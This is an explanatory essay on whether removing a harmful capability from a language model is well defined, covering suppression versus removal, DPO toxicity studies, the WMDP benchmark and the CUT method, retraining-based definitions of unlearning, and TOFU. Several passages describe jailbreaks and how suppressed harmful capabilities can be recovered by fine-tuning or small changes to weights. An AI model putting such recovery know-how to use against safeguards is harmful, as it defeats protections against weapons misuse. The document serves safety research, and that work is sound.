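# Whether the removal of a harmful capability from an AI model is well defined

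## What it means for a model to have or lose a capability

Removing a harmful capability from an AI model means changing the model, or the way its developer trains it, so that people can no longer use it for some dangerous task, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The question of removal arises because general-purpose language models learn from huge collections of text that include much that no developer would choose to teach. Researchers disagree about what removal means. Some hold that a dangerous capability is just a combination of general knowledge and skills, so there is no separate thing to delete, and "removed" has meaning only in comparison with another model. Others hold that developers can cut out specific hazardous facts, and even some parts of a network, with little damage to the rest of the model. Both views depend on some account of what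 it means for a model to have a capability.

### Weights, training and unlearning

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, cut into pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has about 355 million weights, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion. The weights are not labeled, and nobody writes facts into them by hand.

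In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a vast body of text and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to make the true next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Safety fine-tuning aims to make harmful outputs rarer, usually by using human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on those predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model. It raises the probability of the preferred output in each pair, relative to a frozen copy of the original model. Both methods normally penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour.

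Unlearning is any method applied to a trained model to make it lose the influence of some data, a piece of knowledge or a capability. It can aim for suppression, which makes the model less likely to show the capability but leaves whatever produces it in the weights, or for removal, which eliminates whatever produces it. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by which of the two their designers intend. It notes that data protection law may require removal, while a filter on harmful knowledge may need only suppression. It also reviews findings that many methods designed for removal behave in practice like suppression.

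### Facts, skills and capabilities

A fact is a piece of information that a model can state or use, such as which gene a toxin comes from. A skill is a procedure that works on an open-ended range of inputs, such as writing Python. A capability is an outcome that a model can achieve at a specified level of performance, given a specified amount of effort to elicit it. A capability usually draws on many facts and several skills.

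Experimenters treat skills and knowledge as separate targets. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to unlearn a skill, Python coding, using a collection of example functions. They then tried to unlearn a body of knowledge, molecular biology, which they measured with 1,273 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Even Python files contain English as well as code, so before the coding experiment they removed the comments and documentation, because the procedure might otherwise have unlearned English too.

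A model also has tendencies, meaning how often it produces a given kind of output when nobody has pressed for it. Toxic language is largely a problem of tendency. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that dangerous knowledge and toxicity are different unlearning problems because models represent them differently. In their experiments, an objective designed for hazardous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

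### Capability as success under proper trying

One wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including ambiguous wording, an unstable run of generation, and a program that misreads the answer. One right answer is no stronger evidence that the model has the capability, since a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would very occasionally pick the correct ones.

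In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. On their account, a model with a capability must succeed reliably over a range of suitable questions, but not under all conditions. Worked examples in the prompt improve performance on many tasks, and a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round safety fine-tuning, brings out answers that an ordinary prompt does not. The model is the same in each case, so a failure under one prompt cannot show that the capability is missing.

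Reliable success under some prompt is not enough to show a capability, because it may be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can do arithmetic. They therefore propose that a model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions (prompt, sampling method and so on), the following holds reliably across questions: if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task, then the output succeeds at the task. They call being directed at the task "trying", without assuming that models have intentions. One way to test for trying is to vary the input. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the output, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not.

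What matters most for removal is the logical form. "Has the capability" says that *some* way of eliciting it works. "Lacks the capability" therefore says that *every* way fails, and this is a much larger claim. Write E(b) for all the ways of eliciting a capability that cost no more than a budget b, and δ for the success rate that counts as reliable. Then:

- the model has the capability at budget b if at least one method in E(b) gives a success rate of δ or more;
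- the model lacks it at budget b if every method in E(b) gives a success rate below δ.

The threshold and the budget are additions to Harding and Sharadin's definition, but neither is unusual. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes reasoning, sorts tasks similarly, by a model's probability of solving them within a limit on computation. It separates tasks the model has effectively no chance of solving from tasks it solves reliably, and uses the threshold so that lucky guesses don't count as reliable success.

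A claim that a model lacks a capability must specify a budget. Raising the budget can add methods to E(b) but never removes any, so a capability that is absent at one budget may be present at a larger one. With no limit, an attacker could retrain the whole network on any data, and almost no model would lack a capability that its architecture could learn.

How much fine-tuning to include in E(b) is harder to decide. Harding and Sharadin's strict view allows none. They hold that fine-tuning produces a new model, since tuning an old model differs only in degree from training a new one from the old one's weights. It would follow that an attacker who fine-tunes a capability back into a model has not refuted the claim that the earlier model lacked it, though this would be little comfort to a developer who had published the weights. But they also accept that if very little computation is enough,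 that is indirect evidence that the ability was already there, and that the amount needed might serve as a measure of how hard the capability is to elicit. Most researchers who study removal likewise count fine-tuning as elicitation and treat the effort needed to restore a capability as part of the result.

One could define capability more narrowly, by what a model regularly does. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop* defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This definition suits the paper's purpose of finding weak spots and choosing training data to fix them. In safety work, however, it would count a model that refused every malware request in the test set as unable to write malware, so suppressing a capability would be treated as removing it. Attackers choose their own conditions, so consistent refusal under the evaluator's conditions doesn't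 show that an attack would fail.

The conditional account describes safety fine-tuning better. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most harmful tasks, RLHF leaves "if the model tries, it succeeds" true and changes how often the model tries. But the account has trouble with a model whose fine-tuning worked so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin grant that most people would want to say the training had removed the ability, yet the model might still succeed if it tried, and on the conditional account it would then still have the ability. They offer a repair, borrowed from the literature on human agents, that also requires the model to have some course of action "practically open" to it that would lead to success, meaning that the model gives the relevant strings of text a real probability. Under the repaired account, a model that is perfectly suppressed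 has lost the capability, even though every weight that produced it may still be in place. A stricter definition of removal would require examining the inside of the network.

### The toxicity study

In an early and much-cited study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with DPO to produce less toxic text, then examined what the training had changed inside the model.

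Some anatomy is necessary here. As GPT-2 medium processes a token it carries along a list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream, and each of its 24 layers adds something to that list. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two vectors of weights, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The key decides how strongly the neuron responds to the current stream x, and the value is what the neuron then adds:

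output of the block = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · x)

The number mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and σ is a fixed function that keeps mᵢ close to zero when the key and the stream do not match. A value vector that points towards swear words makes them more probable, but only when its key matches the stream.

To find such vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state, using 561,808 online comments labeled as toxic or not. The classifier was right on 94% of the comments held back from training. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the classifier's toxic direction, and many of these promoted obscenities and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, so the vectors caused some of the toxicity.

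DPO did better and brought the toxicity score down to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting ordinary text, rose slightly from 21.7 to 23.3. Yet the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier self (1 means the same direction). The toxic neurons activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which no longer matched the toxic keys. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten so that the neurons would fire more easily. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, a little above where it had started, and perplexity did not get worse.

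This is a plain case of suppression, but it involves one algorithm on one small, old model, and later work has corrected the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), with Lee as a co-author, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They took each original model, set only its toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations, and measured how much of the improvement appeared. If quietening those neurons were the main effect, most of the improvement should have appeared. Adjusting the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of it in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons. A little over half moved away from the toxic direction and the others moved towards it, for a small net reduction in toxicity.

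So the first study was wrong about where most of the suppression happens, in GPT-2 medium as well as in the newer models. Its main conclusion held up better than its proposed mechanism, since seven neurons were enough to bring toxicity back in GPT-2 medium, even though damping such neurons is a minor part of how DPO reduces it. Because the changes are spread thinly across the network, Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network might uncover them. They suspect the cause is the penalty on departing from the original model, which keeps the model fluent but may also keep the safety changes shallow. Atil and colleagues add that there may be no single toxic direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers trained at different layers mostly picked out directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5.

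Harmful behaviour may not always be too diffuse to remove. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a small set of weights, common to several types of harm, underlies harmful responses in the models it examines. Deleting those weights sharply reduced harmful answers under strong jailbreaks and left general abilities largely intact. Deleting the next-ranked weights, or a random set of the same size, did not have the same effect. Harmful answers also dropped when the experimenters prevented the model from refusing, so increased refusal does not fully explain the result. The altered models did, however, refuse harmless requests for financial advice more often. This is better evidence for a removable part than anything in the toxicity studies, but it concerns the production of harmful answers. A network could lose the means of producing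 them and still hold the knowledge of chemistry or biology that they would have drawn on.

### Three questions in "well defined"

The question of whether removal is well defined can mean three different things, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

A claim that a capability has been removed has to specify which outputs count, on which inputs, and at what level of success. Even toxicity scores depend on these choices. Lee and colleagues measured toxicity with one automatic classifier and Yang and colleagues with another, and on the same set of prompts, unmodified GPT-2 medium scored 0.453 in the first study and 0.545 in the second. "Ability to assist with biological weapons" leaves much more to specify than a toxicity score does.

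**Is there a fact about which models have lost the capability?** Even when the target capability is exactly specified, people may mean different things by loss. If loss is a matter of behaviour, a threshold and a budget give a definite answer for every model, though a different budget can give a different answer. If loss means that the parts responsible for the capability are gone, the model must have had parts that were responsible for it and not also for much of what else the model does. The standard formal definition is compatible with both readings. Ren and colleagues state the goal of unlearning as making a model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without the unwanted data, and they allow methods that only add text to the prompt. Such a method could in principle meet the goal perfectly without changing any weights.

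Whether a model has lost a capability might have a definite answer that no practical test would reveal. A claim that the capability is absent covers every elicitation method within a given budget, so a single success refutes it, but failures can't prove it because some method always remains untried. Sondej and colleagues found that their unlearning method withstood retraining on the lost material better than an earlier method did. They tried no other form of elicitation, however, and they leave open whether their method removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover. To settle this, they suggest training the model on some of the supposedly unlearned facts and checking whether others, not included in that training, also return.

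## Deciding what counts as the harmful capability

Anyone who claims to have removed a capability has to specify a target (what was removed), a comparison model (what the altered model should now resemble) and a measure of success. The target usually starts as a description of something people fear, such as help with biological weapons. An unlearning algorithm instead needs a forget set, which is data representing what should go, and usually a retain set, which represents what should stay. Much of the disagreement about whether removal is well defined concerns how to translate the description into data.

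### What a list of training data can capture

Machine unlearning began with targets that were easy to state. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and researchers looked for ways to remove one person's records from a trained model without the expense of retraining it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo et al., 2025) argues that this idea fits generative models badly. People now want to delete things like a fictional character or a dangerous skill, which are not anybody's records.

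Cooper and colleagues sort the targets of removal by how directly they appear in the training data. Observed information is whatever the model saw during training, such as "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information is not in the data but follows from patterns the model has learned. If one document places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan's house in Philadelphia, a model may be able to infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Higher-order concepts are complicated combinations of observed and latent information. Capabilities belong in this category, along with Spiderman, gravity and mathematical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary.

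Cooper and colleagues reserve the word "removal" for observed information, meaning information that appears in the training data. An engineer can search a training dataset, delete the matching entries and train a new model on the rest. Nobody can search and delete from the weights in this way, because no identifiable part of them holds a given document. Other procedures avoid some of the retraining, but they also start from a list of examples to delete. "How to synthesize a toxic molecule" is not an entry in any dataset, so it isn't obvious which examples belong on the list. Developers can target the general pattern by fine-tuning the model or filtering its outputs, but Cooper and colleagues class this as suppression.

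This sense of removal is narrow because it excludes destroying whatever part of a trained network produces a capability. The paper's argument shows that deleting data is an awkward way to specify a capability, but it does not show that networks lack removable parts.

A list of what to delete can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose the target is Spiderman. A developer could delete every copyrighted image of him that they can find, but the model might still learn the character from photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form might work, but it would remove far more than the developer meant to target. A phone number raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like can produce one that its developer deleted.

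Cooper and colleagues give a real example of a list that was too narrow. CommonCanvas is a text-to-image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the training set still included personal photographs in which Mickey appears, such as holiday snapshots from Disney World. When given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognisable Mickey.

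CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse because its training photographs included him, not because it had assembled him from general knowledge of mice and cartoons. The licence rule selected images by their legal status, but people cared about whether the model could draw the character. A search for the character might have caught those photographs. But Cooper and colleagues think that to stop the model from drawing anything too similar, a developer might also have to delete images of other cartoon mice and rodents, which infringe nobody's rights.

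Unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, so deleting whole documents throws away good data. This is one motive for the finer filtering in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Even if the facts to remove are chosen perfectly, taking them out of the training data may change a model's answers to questions that seem unrelated.

### Dual-use science

Knowledge is dual-use when people can apply it for both benefit and harm. Proposals to unlearn dangerous science often assume that a developer can identify and delete a topic such as synthetic biology. Cooper and colleagues object that these topics are broad and underspecified, and draw on information spread across the whole training set.

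They do grant that some data are harmful in themselves or very likely to be put to harmful use. Their examples are non-consensual intimate imagery and the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and they accept that developers may be able to delete such data. Most of the worry lies elsewhere, in dangerous things that a person or a model can put together from innocuous material. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Deleting all of high-school chemistry would be one way to prevent that, but few people would accept the cost. (A formula is also a long way from a finished chemical, as the paper notes.)

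A user can also supply information that the training data lacked. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. A user who enters that person's address and demographic details may still get a correct guess about their health. A user who pastes a deleted virology passage into the prompt and asks the model to reason about it may likewise get the same answer the original model would have given. Developers therefore have to specify whether the target covers only what the model can produce unaided or also what it can do with material the user provides, such as helping someone carry out a recipe they already have but can't follow.

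### Harm as a property of use

Knowing everything a model can output would not be enough to determine which outputs are harmful. Cooper and colleagues imagine a user who has found instructions for a toxic molecule elsewhere but lacks one detail about a single reaction. The model supplies that detail, which is harmless on its own and taught in ordinary chemistry courses. Whether the answer contributes to a weapon depends on what the user already knows and intends to do. Models that propose new drugs raise the same difficulty. Nobody can tell from the model alone whether a proposed molecule is safe to swallow, which is why laboratories run experiments and trials.

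Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape the immune system. He places such requests in a grey zone, where harm depends on who is asking and why. Attackers can exploit this by breaking a plainly harmful question into grey-zone questions that a model would normally answer.

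This creates a problem for removal in particular. A model's response depends on the text it receives, so if the researcher and the attacker type the same words, the model performs the same computation for both, and a developer cannot delete it for only one of them. Wybitul describes unlearning as non-contextual, meaning that the developer removes the knowledge for everyone or for no one. Safety fine-tuning can teach a model to respond to signs of legitimacy in the conversation, but an attacker can fake those signs.

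He proposes keeping the knowledge available but controlling who can reach it. A provider would sort outputs into risk categories and verify users' identities or professional certificates before showing them the more dangerous ones. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, but removal should still be compared with this kind of access control. If the harm lies in the use, restricting users may address it better than changing the weights. Access rules do little, however, once a developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without checks.

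A capability can still be defined clearly, for example as "answers questions about viral surface proteins correctly at least 80% of the time." But the argument undermines the assumption that some capabilities are harmful by nature, so that a developer could find them by inspecting the model. Somebody has to decide whether particular knowledge is too risky to leave in, and that decision depends on facts about users and attackers.

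### Clear cases and targets fixed by policy

One reply is that most useful categories have vague boundaries but still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, yet many men clearly are. Wybitul grants that some requests are clearly harmful and others clearly benign, and the smallpox example shows the same. A developer could remove only what is clearly harmful and leave the borderline cases in place.

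A developer can also decide where the boundary lies, as the law often does. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list controlled compounds and their precursors. Wybitul cites these schedules as evidence that experts can at least sometimes break a dangerous activity into parts and rate each one. Once a developer has adopted such a list and set a success threshold and an elicitation budget, "this model lacks the knowledge on the list" has a definite meaning, even if critics dispute whether the list is a good one.

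A broad list of what to delete may be acceptable in a small field. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only about 0.85% of queries. But verified users would still get answers under his scheme, while deletion would deny those answers to everyone, and the share of queries affected doesn't measure how much the answers matter to a working virologist. Deleting only the clear cases removes too little, because attackers can split a forbidden question into permitted ones. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of parts that harmless work needs. Developers could still specify exactly which of those parts to delete, but any choice would either hinder harmless work or leave the harmful knowledge available.

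The reply answers the objection that removal has no meaningful target, but it doesn't show that reaching that target would reduce harm by much. Cooper and colleagues could accept most of this, since they advise policymakers to define reasonable efforts for a particular purpose and to give up on models that can do "everything but X".

### How the WMDP benchmark fixes a target by proxy

Researchers who try to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge mostly use a test to define what to remove. The best-known test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

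The questions came from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker might go through. For biology, the stages run from forming a plan, through designing, building and testing a pathogen, to releasing it. For computer networks, they run from gathering information about a victim to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Academics and consultants wrote questions that an attacker might face at these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

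Li and colleagues could not ask about the most dangerous knowledge directly, because a public list of such questions would help attackers. They therefore divided knowledge into three levels, labelled green, yellow and red. Green is basic material worth keeping, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Red is the hazardous knowledge itself, such as instructions for making smallpox. Yellow lies between them and includes expert virology and techniques for reconstructing viruses. The benchmark tests yellow knowledge, in the hope that a model without it will also lack red knowledge. A yellow question may concern a precursor to the hazardous knowledge, a component of it, or something closely related to it.

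To check the proxy, they tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public biosecurity questions, before and after unlearning. This is useful evidence that the public questions track more sensitive ones. But the private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format, so the check can't show that either set tracks the ability to carry out an attack.

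An unlearning method then needs a further stand-in for the target, because training on the test questions themselves would defeat the purpose. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the research papers from which their experts had written the questions, and for cybersecurity they gathered relevant documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. The method in the first version of their paper, called CUT, also used keywords such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". For each keyword k, it computed a direction in the model's internal activations:

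h = M₀("You are a novice at k") − M₀("You are an expert at k")

Here M₀ stands for the activations of the original model at a chosen layer. If M is the model during unlearning, x_f a text from the forget set and x_r one from the retain set, training minimised the average of

‖M(x_f) − (M₀(x_f) + c·h)‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards those of a "novice", and the second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. The constant c sets the size of the push, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else. The published version replaces CUT with a method called RMU, which also works on the model's internal representations.

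CUT reduced the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. Guessing would give 25%. Overall accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it fell sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which cover introductory material that the benchmark's own scheme would colour green. Li and colleagues conclude that CUT "unlearns too much". The forget set was too broad for the retain set to correct, because the retain set was general Wikipedia text that did little to distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

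"The WMDP Benchmark" includes chemistry questions but does not try to unlearn chemistry. The people who wrote the test thought these questions were useful for measuring hazard, but were less sure that the safety benefit of unlearning would outweigh the damage to general abilities. Because of this policy decision, a model "unlearned on WMDP" may have kept all its chemistry.

### What a low score leaves open

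Li and colleagues point out that a model that scores well on WMDP may still be harmless, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon. They are less cautious about low scores, which they take to mean that a model "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use.

How likely this is depends partly on how hard anyone has tried to elicit the capability. The standard test uses one prompt format with no worked examples, and takes as the model's answer whichever of A, B, C and D it assigns the highest probability. Li and colleagues also tried two other methods. They trained simple classifiers to find the right answers in the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for text that would jailbreak the larger of their two models, using one question from each field. The search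 jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. These results are evidence against the simplest kind of masking, although the search covered only two questions, a very small sample. Li and colleagues also concede that CUT does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into a model whose weights they hold.

Four-option questions also don't resemble the requests of people who want help with a weapon. Cooper and colleagues note that such questions can't test whether a model reasons well about hazardous material that a user puts in the prompt. A model might fail to recall a protocol and still be able to explain one that a user provides. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which proposes a method for unlearning that survives compression of the model's weights, still tests it on multiple-choice questions and cautions that open-ended formats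 need separate validation. It also reports that existing methods fail when the weights are compressed to 4-bit precision, so a low score may not hold for a compressed copy of the same model.

A low WMDP score is therefore good evidence that the model no longer picks the right answers to questions of this type under the conditions tested. Concluding that the model can't help with a biological attack also requires assuming that yellow knowledge is necessary for red knowledge, that multiple-choice accuracy reflects usable knowledge, and that stronger elicitation would not bring the answers back. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the benchmark provides some for the first and rather less for the other two.

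### How the international reports describe unlearning

Policy documents have tended to skip these steps. Cooper and colleagues single out the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, prepared for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. It claimed that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that could help people make explosives or biological weapons. It also said that the methods are often not robust and can damage knowledge the model should keep.

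Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, repeats those warnings and adds that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on context, and that unlearning makes models safer but sacrifices some positive uses. It also notes that filtering training data seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. If that is right, the filtering that works most reliably also removes the most legitimate knowledge.

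The terminology is still imprecise. In a single table entry, the 2026 edition describes unlearning algorithms as "meant to actively suppress harmful capabilities" and then as "a targeted way of removing" them, which leaves unclear whether the knowledge is still in the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, treats "more robust removal of unwanted capabilities" as a research goal, which implies that current methods fall short.

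The 2026 edition gives two examples of what researchers are trying to make models unlearn: abilities related to biological threats, and the generation of photorealistic images of nude bodies. Much of the harm in the second example comes from the subject's lack of consent, which is not visible in the image, although the capability seems much easier to specify than the first because anyone can recognize nudity. A developer who targets nudity is using a testable substitute for the harm and accepting that the model will also lose the ability to generate some legitimate images.

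## Comparing with a model retrained without the data

Once a developer has chosen what to remove, someone still has to define what a model without it would be like. The oldest precise definition comes from data protection. If a user asks a company to delete her records, the altered model should resemble a comparison model retrained from scratch without them. Evaluators then have to judge only whether the two models differ, not whether an answer is harmful. But this definition requires a list of data to delete, and there may be no such list for a dangerous capability.

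### The exact and approximate definitions

Let D be the training data. The forget set F is a part of D, and the retain set D∖F is the rest. Train is the whole training procedure. Unlearn takes the trained model and F and returns an altered model.

Training involves chance, because the weights start from random numbers and the examples arrive in random order. Two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, so there is no single retrained model to imitate. For this reason, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, the definition compares two probability distributions over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the exact form, which must hold for every D and F:

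distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(D∖F)

Retraining from scratch satisfies this trivially, at the price of another training run. Cheaper methods rarely satisfy it for large models, so researchers usually work with an approximate version. The best-known one borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a computation may depend on any one record. Write U for the model that unlearning produces and R for the retrained model. For every set S of possible models, two inequalities must hold:

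Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

Pr[U ∈ S] is the probability that unlearning ends with a model in S. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small extra difference for rare outcomes. This δ is unrelated to the success threshold that used the same letter earlier. If ε and δ are both zero, this becomes the exact definition.

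Suppose S contains every model that correctly answers a certain question about a toxin, and that 10% of retraining runs would produce such a model, through luck or information from other sources. With ε = 0.5, so that e^ε is about 1.65, and δ = 0.01, the first inequality allows at most 17.5% of unlearning runs to produce such a model (1.65 × 0.10 + 0.01), and the second requires at least about 5.5% ((0.10 − 0.01) / 1.65). A method with a rate of 12% passes this check, and one with 30% fails because too much of the knowledge is left. A method with a rate of 0% also fails, because its models are less likely to answer correctly than models that never saw the data. The inequalities must hold for every S, so passing for one proves little.

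*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) argues that an unlearning method should make a model treat the forget set like examples it has never seen, which is a different goal from making the model worse at them. An image classifier retrained without certain photographs of cats may still recognise most of them, because it has learned about cats from other photographs. An unlearning method that made the original classifier fail on all of them would go far beyond the effect of retraining.

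How much deleting examples should change a model depends on how far the model had memorised them. Triantafillou and colleagues measure memorisation with a standard score, the probability that a model gets an example right when the example is in its training data minus the probability when it isn't. A picture of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high, since no model would guess that label without seeing it in training, while a typical cat picture scores near zero. If every example in F is like the typical cat, correct unlearning leaves the model unchanged.

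### Reserving the word for data deletion

Yoon and colleagues argue that only an attempt to match retraining should be called "machine unlearning". Much of what researchers call unlearning instead makes certain outputs less likely, scrambles the model's internal state on certain inputs, overwrites one fact with another, or trains the model to refuse. On this view, the WMDP experiments, which lowered scores on hazardous questions, are capability suppression because their measure of success was a lower score, not a match with a retrained model.

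Many developers would dislike one consequence of this position. Suppose a company must undo training its model on mathematical reasoning taken without permission from another company's model. If the data taught the model a general skill at mathematics, the model must lose that skill to the extent that a model retrained without the data would lack it. Making it fail only on the problems in the dataset would not be enough. The model may keep any skill that the retrained model would have, and suppressing such a skill would be a mistake.

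This comparison is an awkward test of safety for two reasons. If a developer deletes a set of virology papers, a correct result includes losing the useful knowledge about vaccines that the model learned from them. And if the model can learn enough from the retained data to help an attacker, it passes the test even though it can still help the attacker.

Yoon and colleagues discuss five opposing views, two of which are mostly about words. One is that "unlearning" naturally covers anything that makes a model forget, including dangerous topics, and that such work is valuable and often needs no access to the training data. They agree that it is valuable, but reply that somebody has to choose what counts as the topic and how far the forgetting should spread, whereas no such choice is needed when a forget set and a retrained model define the goal. The other is to keep the broad word and add qualifiers,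 as in "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". They call this a reasonable compromise, provided that each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and its own kind of evidence.

A more practical objection is that in most deployments the danger comes from what users can get out of the model, so it is enough that the model doesn't answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only goal is to control outputs. But a model that refuses a fixed set of questions may still answer paraphrases of them, recover the material after a little fine-tuning, or keep a general skill that the questions didn't test.

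Others object that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for each deletion. The reply is that a definition can be right even when it is expensive to check. Researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller model or a copy saved before training on F, as long as they say what the substitute leaves out.

The remaining objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong thing to imitate. It may give made-up answers where it lacks information, and it may still have learned the supposedly forgotten material from other documents. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning was never meant to guarantee accuracy or silence. They say it is a matter of policy if an application needs a model that stays silent even about what it learned from permitted data. This is consistent, but it concedes the objection for dangerous capabilities. A regulator worried about biological weapons wants a model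 that can't help build them, whichever documents it learned from. Matching a retrained model guarantees this only if the retrained model can't help either.

Researchers still disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues also want to separate the two goals, but they assign the words the other way round. They call the retraining definition "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour using some examples of it. A reader who sees "unlearning" in a safety document can't tell from the word alone which guarantee the developer is offering.

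### How TOFU compares a model with a retrained one

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, built a benchmark in which the comparison with retraining takes little compute. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs. The forget set is the material on 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and the retain set is the material on the rest. Because the authors are invented, the pretraining data could not have included them. The comparison model therefore needs no new pretraining and is the same base model fine-tuned only on the retain set.

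Maini and colleagues compare the models through a quantity they call the truth ratio. One question asks what genre an invented author, Carmen Montenegro, mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. For each question they take five wrong answers and one rewording of the right answer, and compute

truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the reworded right answer)

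with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. They reword the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact phrase the model saw. If a model gives the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the right one 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model that has never heard of Montenegro has little reason to prefer one genre, so its ratio should be nearer to 1.

Each model then has one truth ratio for every question in the forget set. Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model's ratios with the retrained model's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They count a high p-value as good forgetting. As a check, they compared a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all the authors with one fine-tuned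 on 90% of them, using questions about the other 10%, and got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

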